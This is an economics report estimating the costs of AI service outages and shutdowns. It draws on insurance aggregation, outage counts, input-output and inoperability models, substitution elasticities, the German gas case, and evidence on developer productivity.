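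Suppose each of the 4,000 firms in the earlier example has a 1% chance a year of a $210,000 claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 40 claims a year and will rarely see more than 60, so $12.6 million is almost always enough. If all the firms rely on the same model, each year has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 4,000 claims, costing $840 million. Claims average $8.4 million a year in both cases, but with a shared model, an insurer collecting that much in premiums would need 100 years to cover one outage.

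*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies reliance on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run, as the only threat that is new as an insurance problem. Losses from this reliance are not independent and have no clear maximum, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. One of the paper's examples is a regulator pulling a model from the market.

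They found no public product that covers the build-up of such losses across many insurers. Individual policies could still pay out. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* reports that cyber policies contain few restrictions on widespread events, because insurers are competing for customers. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to start adding limits or exclusions for the failure of an AI provider. If they do, insured losses could fall even as society's losses from such a failure grow.

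Catastrophe bonds could spread the risk to investors, who would lose their money if a defined event occurred. But insurers and investors would have to agree on what counts as the event, and the length of an outage may not match the losses it causes. Leung and colleagues used public marketing material and had no claims data, so their study describes what insurers offer, not what they would pay.

### How often AI services fail

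Ookla, the company behind the complaint site Downdetector, has published the most systematic count of AI disruptions. It analysed US reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026 and counted a disruption day whenever a service had more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

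AI services did not necessarily become eight times less reliable, because the threshold for a disruption depends on each service's median number of reports. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, and it had received almost no reports until mid-2025, which lowered its median for the whole period. As more people used it, an ordinary fault could more easily pass the threshold. A day with 300 reports counts as a disruption for a service with a median of 20, but a service with a median of 2,000 could receive 15,000 without reaching its threshold. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in that quarter, yet it had four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025.

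The count also treats a 20-minute login fault the same as an all-day failure. Insurers need to know how many outages outlast the waiting period, and for AI there may have been very few. ChatGPT was down for nearly seven hours on 23 July 2026, and the longest of the three failures on 3 September lasted under four hours. With an eight-hour waiting period, neither day would have led to a claim for lost business.

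Cloud providers have a longer record. *Cloud Down* counted 74 outages at four of them between 2009 and 2015. Of these, 12 lasted at least half a day, five lasted at least a day and a half, and none lasted more than five days. Most hit only part of a provider's network. The record includes nothing like the loss of every provider for three days, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of scenario B, but estimating the scenario's cost doesn't require that probability.

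### Using the method for a shutdown

Scenario B, the three-day loss of all commercial generative AI, suits the insurer's method well because it comes without notice and ends before firms have time to hire or retrain. Since all providers stop at once, an analyst doesn't have to map them and only needs to know which firms use AI and how much of their output they would lose.

Firms that use AI employ roughly 40% of the US workforce. If they also produce 40% of the country's $130 billion in daily output, they produce $156 billion over three days. Using output instead of revenue avoids counting the same goods twice. The 40% figure is probably somewhat high, because the Census data behind it include firms that use only older machine learning.

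| Average output lost at firms that use AI | Loss over three days |
|---|---|
| 2% | $3.1 billion |
| 5% | $7.8 billion |
| 10% | $15.6 billion |
| 30% | $46.8 billion |

The 30% loss from the earlier example is far too high here, because most firms that use AI use it lightly. The $8.2 billion estimate from worker-hours corresponds to an average loss of about 5% at these firms. A loss between 2% and 10% seems reasonable, but this is a judgement, because nobody has measured it.

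An average can also hide how much of the loss falls on a few firms. Suppose firms that produce 2% of US output are built around AI and would lose half their production, while other AI users, with 38% of output, would lose 2%. The first group would lose $3.9 billion and the second $3.0 billion. Finding the few firms that depend heavily on AI would therefore improve the estimate more than another survey of how many firms use it. Insurers' company-by-company data could help if insurers can learn what each firm uses AI for.

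Insurers might pay very little for scenario B. Their policies cover accidents and attacks but often exclude losses caused by government orders. If a government ordered the shutdown, the insured loss could be close to zero even though the cost to society would be the same.

The method does not work for scenario C, in which generative AI never returns. It multiplies an hourly loss by a number of hours, and in *Cloud Down* the loss for six days is slightly more than twice the loss for three. Assuming that losses grow roughly in proportion to time is reasonable for a week but not for years. The longest failure that Lloyd's and AIR modelled lasted 11 days, and they considered anything over a week extreme. Insurance policies also pay only for a limited recovery period, which has no clear meaning if the service never returns.

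Lloyd's five-year scenarios are a closer match because they track GDP through the recovery, but they describe economies repairing the damage from a single shock. If AI were permanently withdrawn, firms would have to find other ways to do the work, and an insurer's record of past outages contains no example of that.

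## Tracing the loss through the economy with input-output models

The $8.2 billion estimate for scenario B, the three-day loss of all commercial generative AI, covers only losses to the firms and workers that use AI themselves. It leaves out indirect losses, such as the repair work a garage loses when an insurer stops paying claims. Economists trace these losses with input-output models, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s from tables of what each industry buys from the others.

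### How an input-output table works

This table describes one day in an imaginary region with two industries, in millions of dollars. Each row gives an industry's sales, and each column gives its costs.

| | To services | To factories | To final users | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Factories | 15 | 0 | 35 | 50 |
| Wages, profits and taxes | 85 | 30 | | |
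| Total | 100 | 50 | 115 | |

Services use $15 million of factory goods to produce $100 million of output, or 15 cents per dollar. Factories use 40 cents of services per dollar of goods. Together the two industries produce $150 million, but the region's GDP is $115 million because they use the other $35 million as inputs.

Economists put the 15 cents and the 40 cents in a grid of numbers, the matrix A. If x stands for the outputs of all industries and d for what final users receive, then Ax is what the industries use up themselves, so:

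x = Ax + d

Moving Ax to the other side gives (I − A)x = d, where I is the matrix version of the number 1. Solving for x gives Leontief's result:

x = (I − A)^-1 d

This is the total amount each industry must produce for final users to receive d, including everything the industries need from each other.

Suppose final users buy $10 million less of factory goods. Factories then need $4 million less of services, service firms need $0.6 million less of goods, factories need $0.24 million less of services, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Factory output falls by $10.6 million and services by $4.3 million, a total of $14.9 million. GDP falls by only $10 million, because the other $4.9 million is output that the two industries would have sold to each other. Reporting the $14.9 million as lost GDP would be double counting, like adding a parts maker's revenue to its customer's.

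### From lost output to inoperability

For disasters, researchers usually work with percentages. Haimes and Jiang proposed the inoperability model in 2001, and Santos and Haimes later adapted it to crises such as the effect of the September 11 attacks on US air travel, according to *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023). Inoperability is the share of an industry's normal output that it cannot produce, from 0 to 1. The model is:

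q = A\*q + c\*

Here c\* is the direct shock to each industry, measured as lost deliveries to final users divided by the industry's normal output. q is each industry's total inoperability. A\* contains the same trade as A, but as a share of the seller's output. In the imaginary region, services sell 20% of their output to factories, and factories sell 30% of theirs to services, so A\* contains 0.2 and 0.3.

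Suppose an AI shutdown directly costs services 10% of their output and factories 2%. The model becomes two equations:

q₁ = 0.2q₂ + 0.10

q₂ = 0.3q₁ + 0.02

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.94q₁ = 0.104, so services lose 11.1% of their output and factories lose 5.3%. Multiplying each percentage by the sector's normal output gives its loss in money.

| | Normal output | Direct shock | Total inoperability | Direct loss | Total loss |
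|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | $100 million | 10% | 11.1% | $10.0 million | $11.1 million |
| Factories | $50 million | 2% | 5.3% | $1.0 million | $2.7 million |
| Both | $150 million | | | $11.0 million | $13.7 million |

The indirect loss is $2.7 million, about a quarter of the direct loss. Factories hardly use AI, but their total loss is more than twice their direct loss because service firms order fewer goods. As before, the indirect loss is output that the industries would have sold to each other, and GDP falls by only $11 million.

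### Letting industries recover at different speeds

The basic model has no time in it. The dynamic version, which Orsi and Santos (2009), in *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia*, applied to a flu pandemic, calculates each day's inoperability from the day before:

q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c\*(t) − q(t)]

The term in brackets is the gap between the level the losses are moving toward and their current level, and K contains the share of that gap that each industry closes in a day. When AI returns, c\* drops to zero and the losses shrink at a speed that depends on K.

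*Electricity Supply Interruptions* (Poudineh and Jamasb, 2017) gives a formula for estimating these recovery rates. If an industry buys nothing from itself, its rate is ln(starting inoperability ÷ final inoperability) ÷ recovery time. An industry that recovers from 10% inoperability to 1% in ten days has a rate of 0.23 a day and loses about 0.4 days of output while recovering. One that takes thirty days has a rate of 0.08 a day and loses about 1.2 days of output. An industry loses 0.3 days of output in a three-day shutdown that stops 10% of its production, so it can lose more during the recovery than during the shutdown.

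In the four-week pandemic that Orsi and Santos modeled, inoperability fell steeply as soon as everyone returned to work, but it took another 63 days to fall to 1% of its peak in every industry. AI users would probably recover faster, since most of them only have to log in again. Their main delay would be the backlog, which the model handles badly because inoperability cannot fall below zero. For example, the model cannot represent an insurer that, once the AI is back, settles 100 more claims a day than usual.

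The dynamic version also allows a different shock each day. A study of the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern US put the inoperability of the electricity industry at 26% on the first day, 20% on the second and 7% on the third, as engineers restored power. An analyst could use this to model an AI shutdown in which the direct loss grows each day.

### Building a shock for a product that has no industry

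An analyst modelling a blackout starts by cutting the output of the electricity industry. The same step isn't possible for AI because the US national accounts have no line for it, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) confirm in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. According to Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, in *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP*, the tables track three types of circular saw blade for woodworking separately but mix AI with other products in semiconductors, software, data services and research.

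Highfill and colleagues at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis suggest measuring AI with a satellite account, a supplementary set of statistics that cuts across the standard industries. Statisticians would choose the product categories that contain AI, estimate AI's share of each from outside data such as company reports, and add up the results by industry. The Bureau has done this for the digital economy, which it put at 10% of GDP in 2022. Private researchers have made a first attempt at a total for AI. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8% of GDP.

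Even a satellite account would measure what the AI sector earns, not how much its users depend on it. Taking $250 billion a year out of the economy removes about $1 billion per working day, whatever users would lose. The same problem affects any shock scaled by spending. Poudineh and Jamasb set the direct shock to each Scottish industry in proportion to electricity's share of its output. Applied to AI, this rule would give almost every industry a shock near zero, because most firms spend so little on it. It would also treat the imaginary insurers Harbour and Kestrel as equally exposed if their AI bills were the same, even though Harbour kept its claims handlers and Kestrel let them go.

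The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing* notes that the shift from owning hardware and software to renting computing on demand complicates the statistics. A server that a firm buys is an investment and goes in the column for final users. If the firm rents the same computing power, the payment appears as a purchase from another industry, so the firm looks more dependent on its suppliers even though its work hasn't changed.

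Pandemic models offer a better template because labour, like AI, isn't an industry. Orsi and Santos first estimated how many people would be off sick, then converted the absences into a shock for each industry according to its reliance on its workforce. That reliance was 81% for a group that included federal employees, 46% for professional services and 4% for real estate. *Epidemiological and economic impact of COVID-19 in the US* does much the same, treating labour as an input that comes from outside the network of industries and becomes partly unavailable during the pandemic. For an AI shutdown, the analyst can instead use each industry's dependence on AI, from the index described earlier.

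The industry figures in this example for scenario B are invented, but they average to the 7% of work hours and 30% loss rate used in the $8.2 billion estimate.

| Group of industries | Share of GDP | Hours with AI | Direct shock | Direct loss over three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, media and telecoms | 6% | 24% | 7.2% | $1.7 billion |
| Finance, property and professional services | 24% | 12% | 3.6% | $3.4 billion |
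| Health, education and government | 25% | 5% | 1.5% | $1.5 billion |
| Shops, transport and hospitality | 20% | 4% | 1.2% | $0.9 billion |
| Factories, farms, mines, energy and construction | 25% | 2.5% | 0.75% | $0.7 billion |
| Whole economy | 100% | 7% | 2.1% | $8.2 billion |

Real figures would need surveys by industry. Highfill and Samuels ranked broad sectors by AI use in Census surveys. Information, real estate, professional services and company management were in the top quarter in both 2018 and 2022, and agriculture, mining and construction were in the bottom quarter both times. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which sectors should get the large shocks, but not to the size of those shocks, because firms that had only tested AI counted as users.

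The tables of trade between industries are also old. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026) uses the OECD's 2025 release, which covers 50 industries in 80 economies but ends in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If firms now use AI for work they once bought from translators or law firms, the tables overstate their links with those suppliers.

### How large indirect losses are in similar studies

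Most of the evidence comes from blackouts. In *Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather*, Oughton, Skelton and colleagues (2017) modelled one-day US power failures after a solar storm. They assumed that all production stopped wherever the power was out, then traced the effects upstream to the suppliers of the stopped firms and downstream to those firms' customers. They used Leontief's model for the upstream effects and, for the downstream effects, a variant by Ghosh in which each industry always sells the same share of its output to each customer. On average, the direct loss was only 49% of the total. Another 39% was indirect loss elsewhere in the US, and the rest fell on other countries.

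The ratio of indirect to direct losses depended on the size of the blackout. In the smallest, which affected 8% of the population, the US lost about 94 cents indirectly for every dollar it lost directly. In the largest, which affected 66%, it lost about 47 cents. A firm that has lost power cannot lose the same output again when its supplier stops. The researchers also capped the total loss at one day's GDP, and the largest blackout reached that cap.

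Sprintson and Oughton (2026), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*, used three models to estimate losses from the same real blackouts. For the 2021 Texas blackouts, one way of measuring the interruption gave a direct loss of $66.7 million in electricity that households did not receive. Based on that figure, the indirect loss was $45 million in the inoperability model, $84 million in a combined Leontief and Ghosh model, and $4.46 billion in a "critical input" model, which assumes that if a given percentage of electricity is missing, every industry loses the same percentage of its output.

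| Study | Event | Model | Indirect loss per dollar of direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oughton and colleagues | Solar storm, one day | Leontief and Ghosh | $0.47 to $0.94 within the US |
| Sprintson and Oughton | Texas, 2021 | Inoperability | $0.68 |
| Sprintson and Oughton | Texas, 2021 | Leontief and Ghosh | $1.26 |
| Sprintson and Oughton | Texas, 2021 | Critical input | $67 |
| Anderson and colleagues, cited by Sprintson and Oughton | North-eastern US, 2003 | Inoperability, with downstream losses | $2.08 |

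The $67 is high because the direct loss includes only the value of the electricity. The solar storm study counts all production inside the blackout zone as direct loss, which makes its ratio much lower. An analyst who borrows a ratio therefore has to check what the study counted as direct loss. The $8.2 billion for AI is lost production, not unpaid AI bills, so the solar storm ratios are the closest match.

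Measuring the blackout by lost kilowatt-hours instead of households without power roughly tripled all three Texas estimates. Sprintson and Oughton compared their results with outside figures for the same event, but these ranged from $664 million to $27.2 billion, too wide a range to show which model was right.

Poudineh and Jamasb used the dynamic version to estimate the value of each megawatt-hour lost in Scotland, which rose from £4,300 for a one-minute interruption to about £8,100 for three hours or more. Dividing GDP by electricity sales gives £3,565, partly because GDP leaves out the lost leisure that they included. The industries with the highest inoperability, meaning the largest share of output lost, were not the ones that lost the most money. Coal mining ranked second for inoperability because power stations were its main customers, but it was too small to reach the top ten for economic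 loss. Health ranked second for economic loss but was outside the top ten for inoperability. An official deciding which industries to exempt from an AI shutdown would also get a different list depending on the measure used.

Usable ratios are harder to find for internet and cloud failures. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts*, from the research organisation RAND, extends input-output analysis to cyber incidents and distinguishes between failures with a common cause and failures that cascade from one firm to the next. Scenario B would begin as a common-cause failure and then cascade. Insurers' estimates often omit the cascade. Parametrix's *Cloud Outage and the Fortune 500* excludes firms that depend on the cloud through their suppliers and acknowledges that such links would increase the loss.

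### What fixed proportions get wrong

In Leontief's model, each industry always needs the same inputs in the same proportions. In the imaginary region, a dollar of factory goods takes 40 cents of services, however scarce services become. Real firms find other suppliers, use up stocks, postpone maintenance and work overtime later. Sprintson and Oughton cite work by the economist Adam Rose and colleagues in which models without such adjustments overestimated losses by up to 41% in one case and nearly 70% in another. They also cite Jan Oosterhaven, another economist, who recommends treating the results as an upper bound. The error grows with the length of the shutdown, because firms have more time to adjust.

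Over a few days, the model can instead understate losses. Both Leontief's model and the inoperability model pass losses upstream, from customers to suppliers. When service firms produce less, they order fewer factory goods, but the equations don't reduce a factory's output when it can't get the services it needs. Suppose services can produce only 90% of their normal output and share the shortage equally among their customers. Factories then receive $18 million of services instead of $20 million and can make only $45 million of goods. This is a 10% loss of output, almost twice the 5.3% that the inoperability model gave.

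The Ghosh model sends losses downstream, but it treats inputs as interchangeable, as if a factory short of software could use more steel. It also measures an input's importance by its price. *Socio-Economic Impact of the Covid-19 Pandemic in the U.S* notes a similar weakness in its own model, which could understate the damage from losing an industry such as utilities because other industries need it more than its price reflects. Price would also understate the importance of a cheap AI tool that sorts documents for a tax office.

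Input-output models can also overstate the loss from an economy-wide shutdown, because they add cancelled orders to output that industries could not have produced anyway. If every industry's capacity falls by 2%, each also needs 2% less from the others, so the total loss is only 2%. But an analyst who enters 2% as the direct shock to both industries in the imaginary region gets total losses of 2.6% and 2.8%. Oughton and colleagues dealt with this by calculating a range. At the low end, the shocks fall along the same supply chains and overlap, and at the high end they do not overlap at all. AI use is spread across most industries, so the low end is the better guide to scenario B.

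### Models that allow firms to adapt

Researchers have answered these objections with more flexible models. In economist Stéphane Hallegatte's adaptive model for natural disasters, an industry can produce only as much as its orders, capacity and supplies all allow. Industries can raise their capacity somewhat above normal to catch up, and customers can switch suppliers. A later version adds stocks, which for office work would mean work finished ahead of time, such as tested code ready for release. Sprintson and Oughton report that changing the assumptions about stocks can double the estimated loss, but nobody has measured how many days of finished work firms hold.

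Other models represent individual firms instead of industries, because an industry average can hide a bottleneck. A 10% loss of output in services may barely affect factories if every service firm slows down a little, but it will clearly affect them if the whole loss comes from one payroll company that serves half of them. Hiroyasu Inoue and Yasuyuki Todo are known for building such models from supply links between Japanese firms. Inoue and colleagues simulated the power cuts after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, using a survey to estimate how long factories stayed shut and allowing for recovery and substitution. Sprintson and Oughton report that the estimated loss was ¥2.7 trillion.

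*Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) describes an experiment that would suit AI outages. The model sets one firm's output to zero for 12 time steps, then lets it restart and tracks the whole economy until step 30. It reports the peak loss and the total loss over time, which can rank firms differently. A payment company's failure might cause a high peak loss but a quick recovery, while a software supplier's failure might do little damage on any one day but delay its customers for weeks. To run the experiment for AI, an analyst would need to know which firms supply which, and which of them cannot work without AI. The information about AI dependence may be hard to get, since insurers have struggled to find out what even a single customer uses AI for.

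Computable general equilibrium models add prices to the input-output method. If AI disappears, the wages of people who can do its work rise, some customers decide the work is no longer worth paying for, and others train for the better-paid jobs. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) lists what these models can capture that the input-output method cannot, including substitution and effects that are not proportional to the shock. Rose and Liao used one to study water supply interruptions in Portland, Oregon, so that they could include what businesses do to limit their losses, such as using less water or replacing it. According to Orsi and Santos, Rose regards such models as an extension of input-output analysis, not a replacement for it.

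General equilibrium models normally assume that prices have had time to balance supply and demand. But three days after a shutdown, the insurer would not yet have interviewed new claims handlers. A general equilibrium model with ordinary settings would therefore underestimate the cost of a short shutdown, just as assuming fixed proportions overestimates the cost of a long one.

### Choosing a model for each scenario

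The suspension behind scenario A caused no detectable direct loss among programmers. Applying any ratio to a loss near zero gives another loss near zero, so an input-output model would add little except false precision. The possible exception is a company that sells a product built on the unavailable AI model and cannot quickly replace that model. Only a firm-level model could trace the effect on the company's customers.

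For scenario B, an adaptive model with stocks would be the best choice if the data existed. In an earlier version of their paper, Sprintson and Oughton (2025) recommend the critical input model for short outages because it leaves out restoration and changes in behaviour. For AI, that model is more useful as an upper bound. If every industry needed software, media and telecoms in fixed proportions and had no stocks, the 7.2% shock to that group would reduce the whole economy's output by 7.2%, costing $28 billion over three days. The lower bound is the direct loss of $8.2 billion, before people make up any of the work.

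The true figure is probably much nearer the floor. Existing software keeps running when programmers slow down, phone networks still work when a call centre loses its chatbot, and most firms can wait three days for a report. Using the 47 cents from the largest solar storm blackout, where most firms were already affected directly, gives a total of about $12 billion. The range of $8 billion to $12 billion is a judgement, because that ratio comes from a very different event. The range could be too low if AI has become essential to a service that many other firms depend on, such as payments or freight booking.

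In scenario C, generative AI never returns, and the assumption of fixed proportions becomes unrealistic. Keeping the 7.2% bottleneck in place for a year would imply a loss of $2.3 trillion, more than three times the $680 billion from extending the direct loss of 2.1%. Software companies would hire and retrain long before the year was over, and their customers would buy simpler products. An adaptive model suits the first months, and a general equilibrium model suits the period after that. The general equilibrium estimate would depend heavily on how easily people and older software can replace AI, a number that has to come from outside the model.

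## How the cost grows as adoption spreads

How easily people and older software can replace AI also determines how fast the cost of a permanent shutdown rises. The cost can grow because the economy spends more on AI or because these fallbacks get worse. A useful starting point for separating the two causes is a rule about small losses that ignores fallbacks.

### Small losses and Hulten's theorem

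The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that when one part of a competitive economy becomes slightly less productive, the percentage fall in total output equals that part's percentage productivity loss multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) gives oil as an example. If oil sales are 2% of GDP and producers get 1% less oil from the same inputs, output falls by about 0.02%. As with electricity, the price of an input measures what firms lose when they have slightly less of it, so the details of supply chains and substitutes don't change the result.

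Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the US AI sector made up 0.8% of GDP in 2025. By Hulten's theorem, a 10% cut in AI services would cost about 0.08% of GDP, or $26 billion a year. Extending the rule to a complete withdrawal gives $260 billion, which is what the AI costs. This estimate is too low because it values every use of AI at the price of the least valuable one.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) illustrates the problem by comparing electricity with Walmart. Losing a large part of the electricity supply would do more damage, because a factory without power has to stop, while Walmart's shoppers can go to another store. The theorem predicts the same damage in both cases because each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP.

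They correct the theorem by adding a second term, which depends on how the input's share of spending changes. When an input becomes scarce and buyers cannot easily replace it, its price rises sharply and its share increases, so each further unit lost costs more. The analyst multiplies the loss by the average of the input's shares before and after the shortage. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. Allowing for this change nearly triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks, from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%.

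For single firms, the correction usually goes in the opposite direction. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to need each other's products, while firms within an industry compete, so a failed firm's customers can switch to its rivals. Scenario A, in which one provider loses its newest models, resembles the loss of a firm. Scenario C, in which all generative AI disappears for good, is closer to the loss of an industry.

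The corrected formula still cannot estimate the cost of scenario C, because it requires AI's share of spending after the shock, and in scenario C there is no AI left to buy.

### Withdrawing AI completely

For a complete withdrawal, economists need a formula that covers every level of supply down to zero. The usual choice assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. An elasticity of 2 means that if AI becomes 1% more expensive relative to other inputs, firms cut their use of it relative to those inputs by 2%. If a is AI's share of costs and m is the fraction of AI that remains, output as a fraction of normal is:

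y = [a × m^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − a]^(σ/(σ − 1))

In a complete withdrawal m is zero. If σ is above 1, the first term disappears:

y = (1 − a)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The table gives the share of output lost.

| AI's share of costs (a) | σ = 5 | σ = 2 | σ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 12.3% | 19.0% | 46.9% |
| 20% | 24.3% | 36.0% | 73.8% |

At a fixed elasticity (σ), the loss grows no faster than AI's share of costs. With σ at 2, quadrupling the share from 5% to 20% multiplies the loss by 3.7. So if the cost of a shutdown rises faster than spending on AI, fallbacks must be disappearing, which lowers σ. With the share fixed at 5%, a fall in σ from 2 to 1.2 nearly triples the loss.

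When σ is 1 or below, a complete withdrawal reduces output to zero, however little AI costs. With σ at 1 and a share of 5%, losing 90% of AI reduces output by 10.9%, and losing 99% reduces it by 20.6%. A σ of 1 or below cannot describe generative AI today, since the US economy ran almost entirely without it until 2022. It would describe an economy that no longer had any way to work without AI.

Published elasticities fall on both sides of 1. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, cites US estimates of 0.5 to 0.7, but these are for ordinary capital and labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets the elasticity between AI and labour at 2. Withdrawing AI would stop the economy if the elasticity were 0.5 to 0.7, and would cause a loss of about twice what AI costs if it were 2. Neither figure was estimated for a withdrawal, so an analyst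 can't simply use either.

Another option is to work backwards from an existing estimate. The direct loss in scenario B, the three-day shutdown, was 2.1% of output. With a share of 0.8%, that implies a σ of about 1.6. This value is only a placeholder, because the 2.1% includes a guessed loss rate and the AI sector's output is not exactly what users spend on AI.

The same calculation for households gives about 1.07, since their total benefit in 2024 was about 15 times what the AI companies earned. That high ratio probably reflects free access more than a lack of alternatives. But it is a reason for caution about the formula, because at 1.07 even a share of 0.8% would mean a loss of about 12%.

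The share a must be AI's share of costs, not the share of work in which people use it. People use AI in about 7% of work hours, but setting a to 7% would give a loss of more than 7% at any elasticity, because the formula would remove the human work done in those hours along with the AI.

### The dispute over Russian gas

Economists argued publicly about elasticities in 2022. Germany was importing 55% of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, estimated that ending Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5% to 3%. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations forecast losses of 6% to 12%. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models, and the government kept importing the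 gas.

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, looked back on the argument. The first two had worked on the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. They show how much depends on σ when gas is 1% of costs and its supply falls by 20%:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% |

With an elasticity of zero, a fifth of the country's workers and machines would be idle. An elasticity of only 0.05 removes most of the loss, because gas is such a small part of total costs that firms can afford to spend heavily to use less of it.

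Russia cut gas deliveries in June 2022 and shut its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. From July to the following March, Germany used about 20% less gas than in earlier years, and its industry used 26% less. GDP still grew by almost 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20%, but the chain reaction that many had feared did not happen, and other industries declined only slightly.

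Firms and households adapted in ways that engineers tended to overlook. Some glassmakers switched their furnaces to fuel oil. Other manufacturers imported gas-intensive products, such as ammonia, instead of making them. Moll and colleagues argue that industry leaders may have been right about their own production processes but wrong about the economy. A firm that cannot work without AI could make the same mistake if it assumed that its customers had nowhere else to go.

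The outcome rules out the highest forecasts. For a forecast of a 12% loss to be right, German GDP would have had to be on course to grow by about 12%. But nobody knows how Germany would have done with Russian gas, so we can't tell from the outcome whether the loss was 1% or 3%.

Government policy also helped. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, notes that the forecasts assumed prices would still give people a reason to adapt. According to Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023), the German government helped with bills through lump sums based on past gas use, so anyone who used less gas still saved money. After an AI shutdown, the wages of people who can do the work would give people a similar reason to adapt. A government that froze those wages would slow the recovery.

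The German case is encouraging about a partial loss of AI, but less so about scenario C. Germany gave up the least valuable fifth of its gas use, whereas scenario C removes the most valuable uses of AI as well. If the elasticity were 0.05, losing all its gas would have halted the German economy. Germany could also buy from abroad. American firms could import code or translations from countries that still had AI, but not in a worldwide shutdown.

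Elasticities also rise as people have longer to adjust, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. For example, nobody can convert a glass furnace overnight, but some firms did it within months. Scenario C therefore needs one elasticity for the first week and a higher one for the following year.

### Rising stakes in software

Programming gives an early indication of how much more people could lose in an AI shutdown as the tools improve. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They studied three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone.

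Developers submitted 40% more commits (batches of code) after adopting completion tools. Adding the first kind of agent raised the total gain to 140%, and adding the second raised it to 180%. If developers lost all these tools and returned to their old output, commits would fall by 29% for those who had only completion tools, 58% for those who had added the first kind of agent, and 64% for those who had added both.

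Finished software increased much less. With all three generations, the number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. A return to the old level would therefore cut releases by 23%. Even that may overstate the loss to society, because Demirer and colleagues found that the total number of new apps on four large app stores and download sites rose, but how much people used new apps did not. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, perhaps because they were starting a big project, so the tools may not have caused all of the gains.

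*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports a smaller effect at Microsoft, where engineers who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more proposed changes than they otherwise would have. Most of these engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% measures what agents added beyond those tools.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between commits and releases to the work people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. This differs from the elasticity between AI and its fallback, since a programmer can write code in place of AI even though more code can't replace a review.

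When the elasticity of substitution (σ) between stages of work is low, speeding up one stage raises output only a little, but slowing it down can lower output a lot. Suppose writing code is 30% of a software team's costs, σ between writing and the other stages is 0.25, and AI doubles the amount of code. The team's output rises by only 11%. If AI disappears and the programmers go back to their old pace, output falls by 10%. But if the team has let programmers go and can write only half as much code as before AI, output falls by 38%.

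### What happens to the fallbacks

Changes in hiring are the most gradual threat to fallbacks. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, cite early evidence that AI is affecting young workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs, and warn that young people could miss out on learning on the job. The loss of this experience would matter more in a shutdown each year. If a profession loses 10% of its experienced people a year and all its recruits learn to work only with AI, 59% of the original group remain after five years and 35% after ten. Existing workers may also get out of practice, although the evidence on that is mixed.

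Firms may also build things that their staff cannot maintain. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, tracked 5,346 developers who started using Claude Code. In the month they adopted it, they worked in 2.5 more programming languages than expected, compared with an average of 0.9 before. Quispe and Xu stress that this expands what developers can produce, not what they know how to do. A Python specialist who writes a Rust program with an agent's help may be unable to fix it alone.

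About two thirds of the increase remained when Quispe and Xu left out all commits that named Claude as co-author. Some developers may have learned enough to work in the new languages, or they may have used AI without recording it. The timing is also ambiguous, since a developer may install an agent because a new project requires an unfamiliar language.

The move from assistants to agents probably lowers σ too, because someone who has handed over a whole task has to work out what the agent was doing before they can continue the work.

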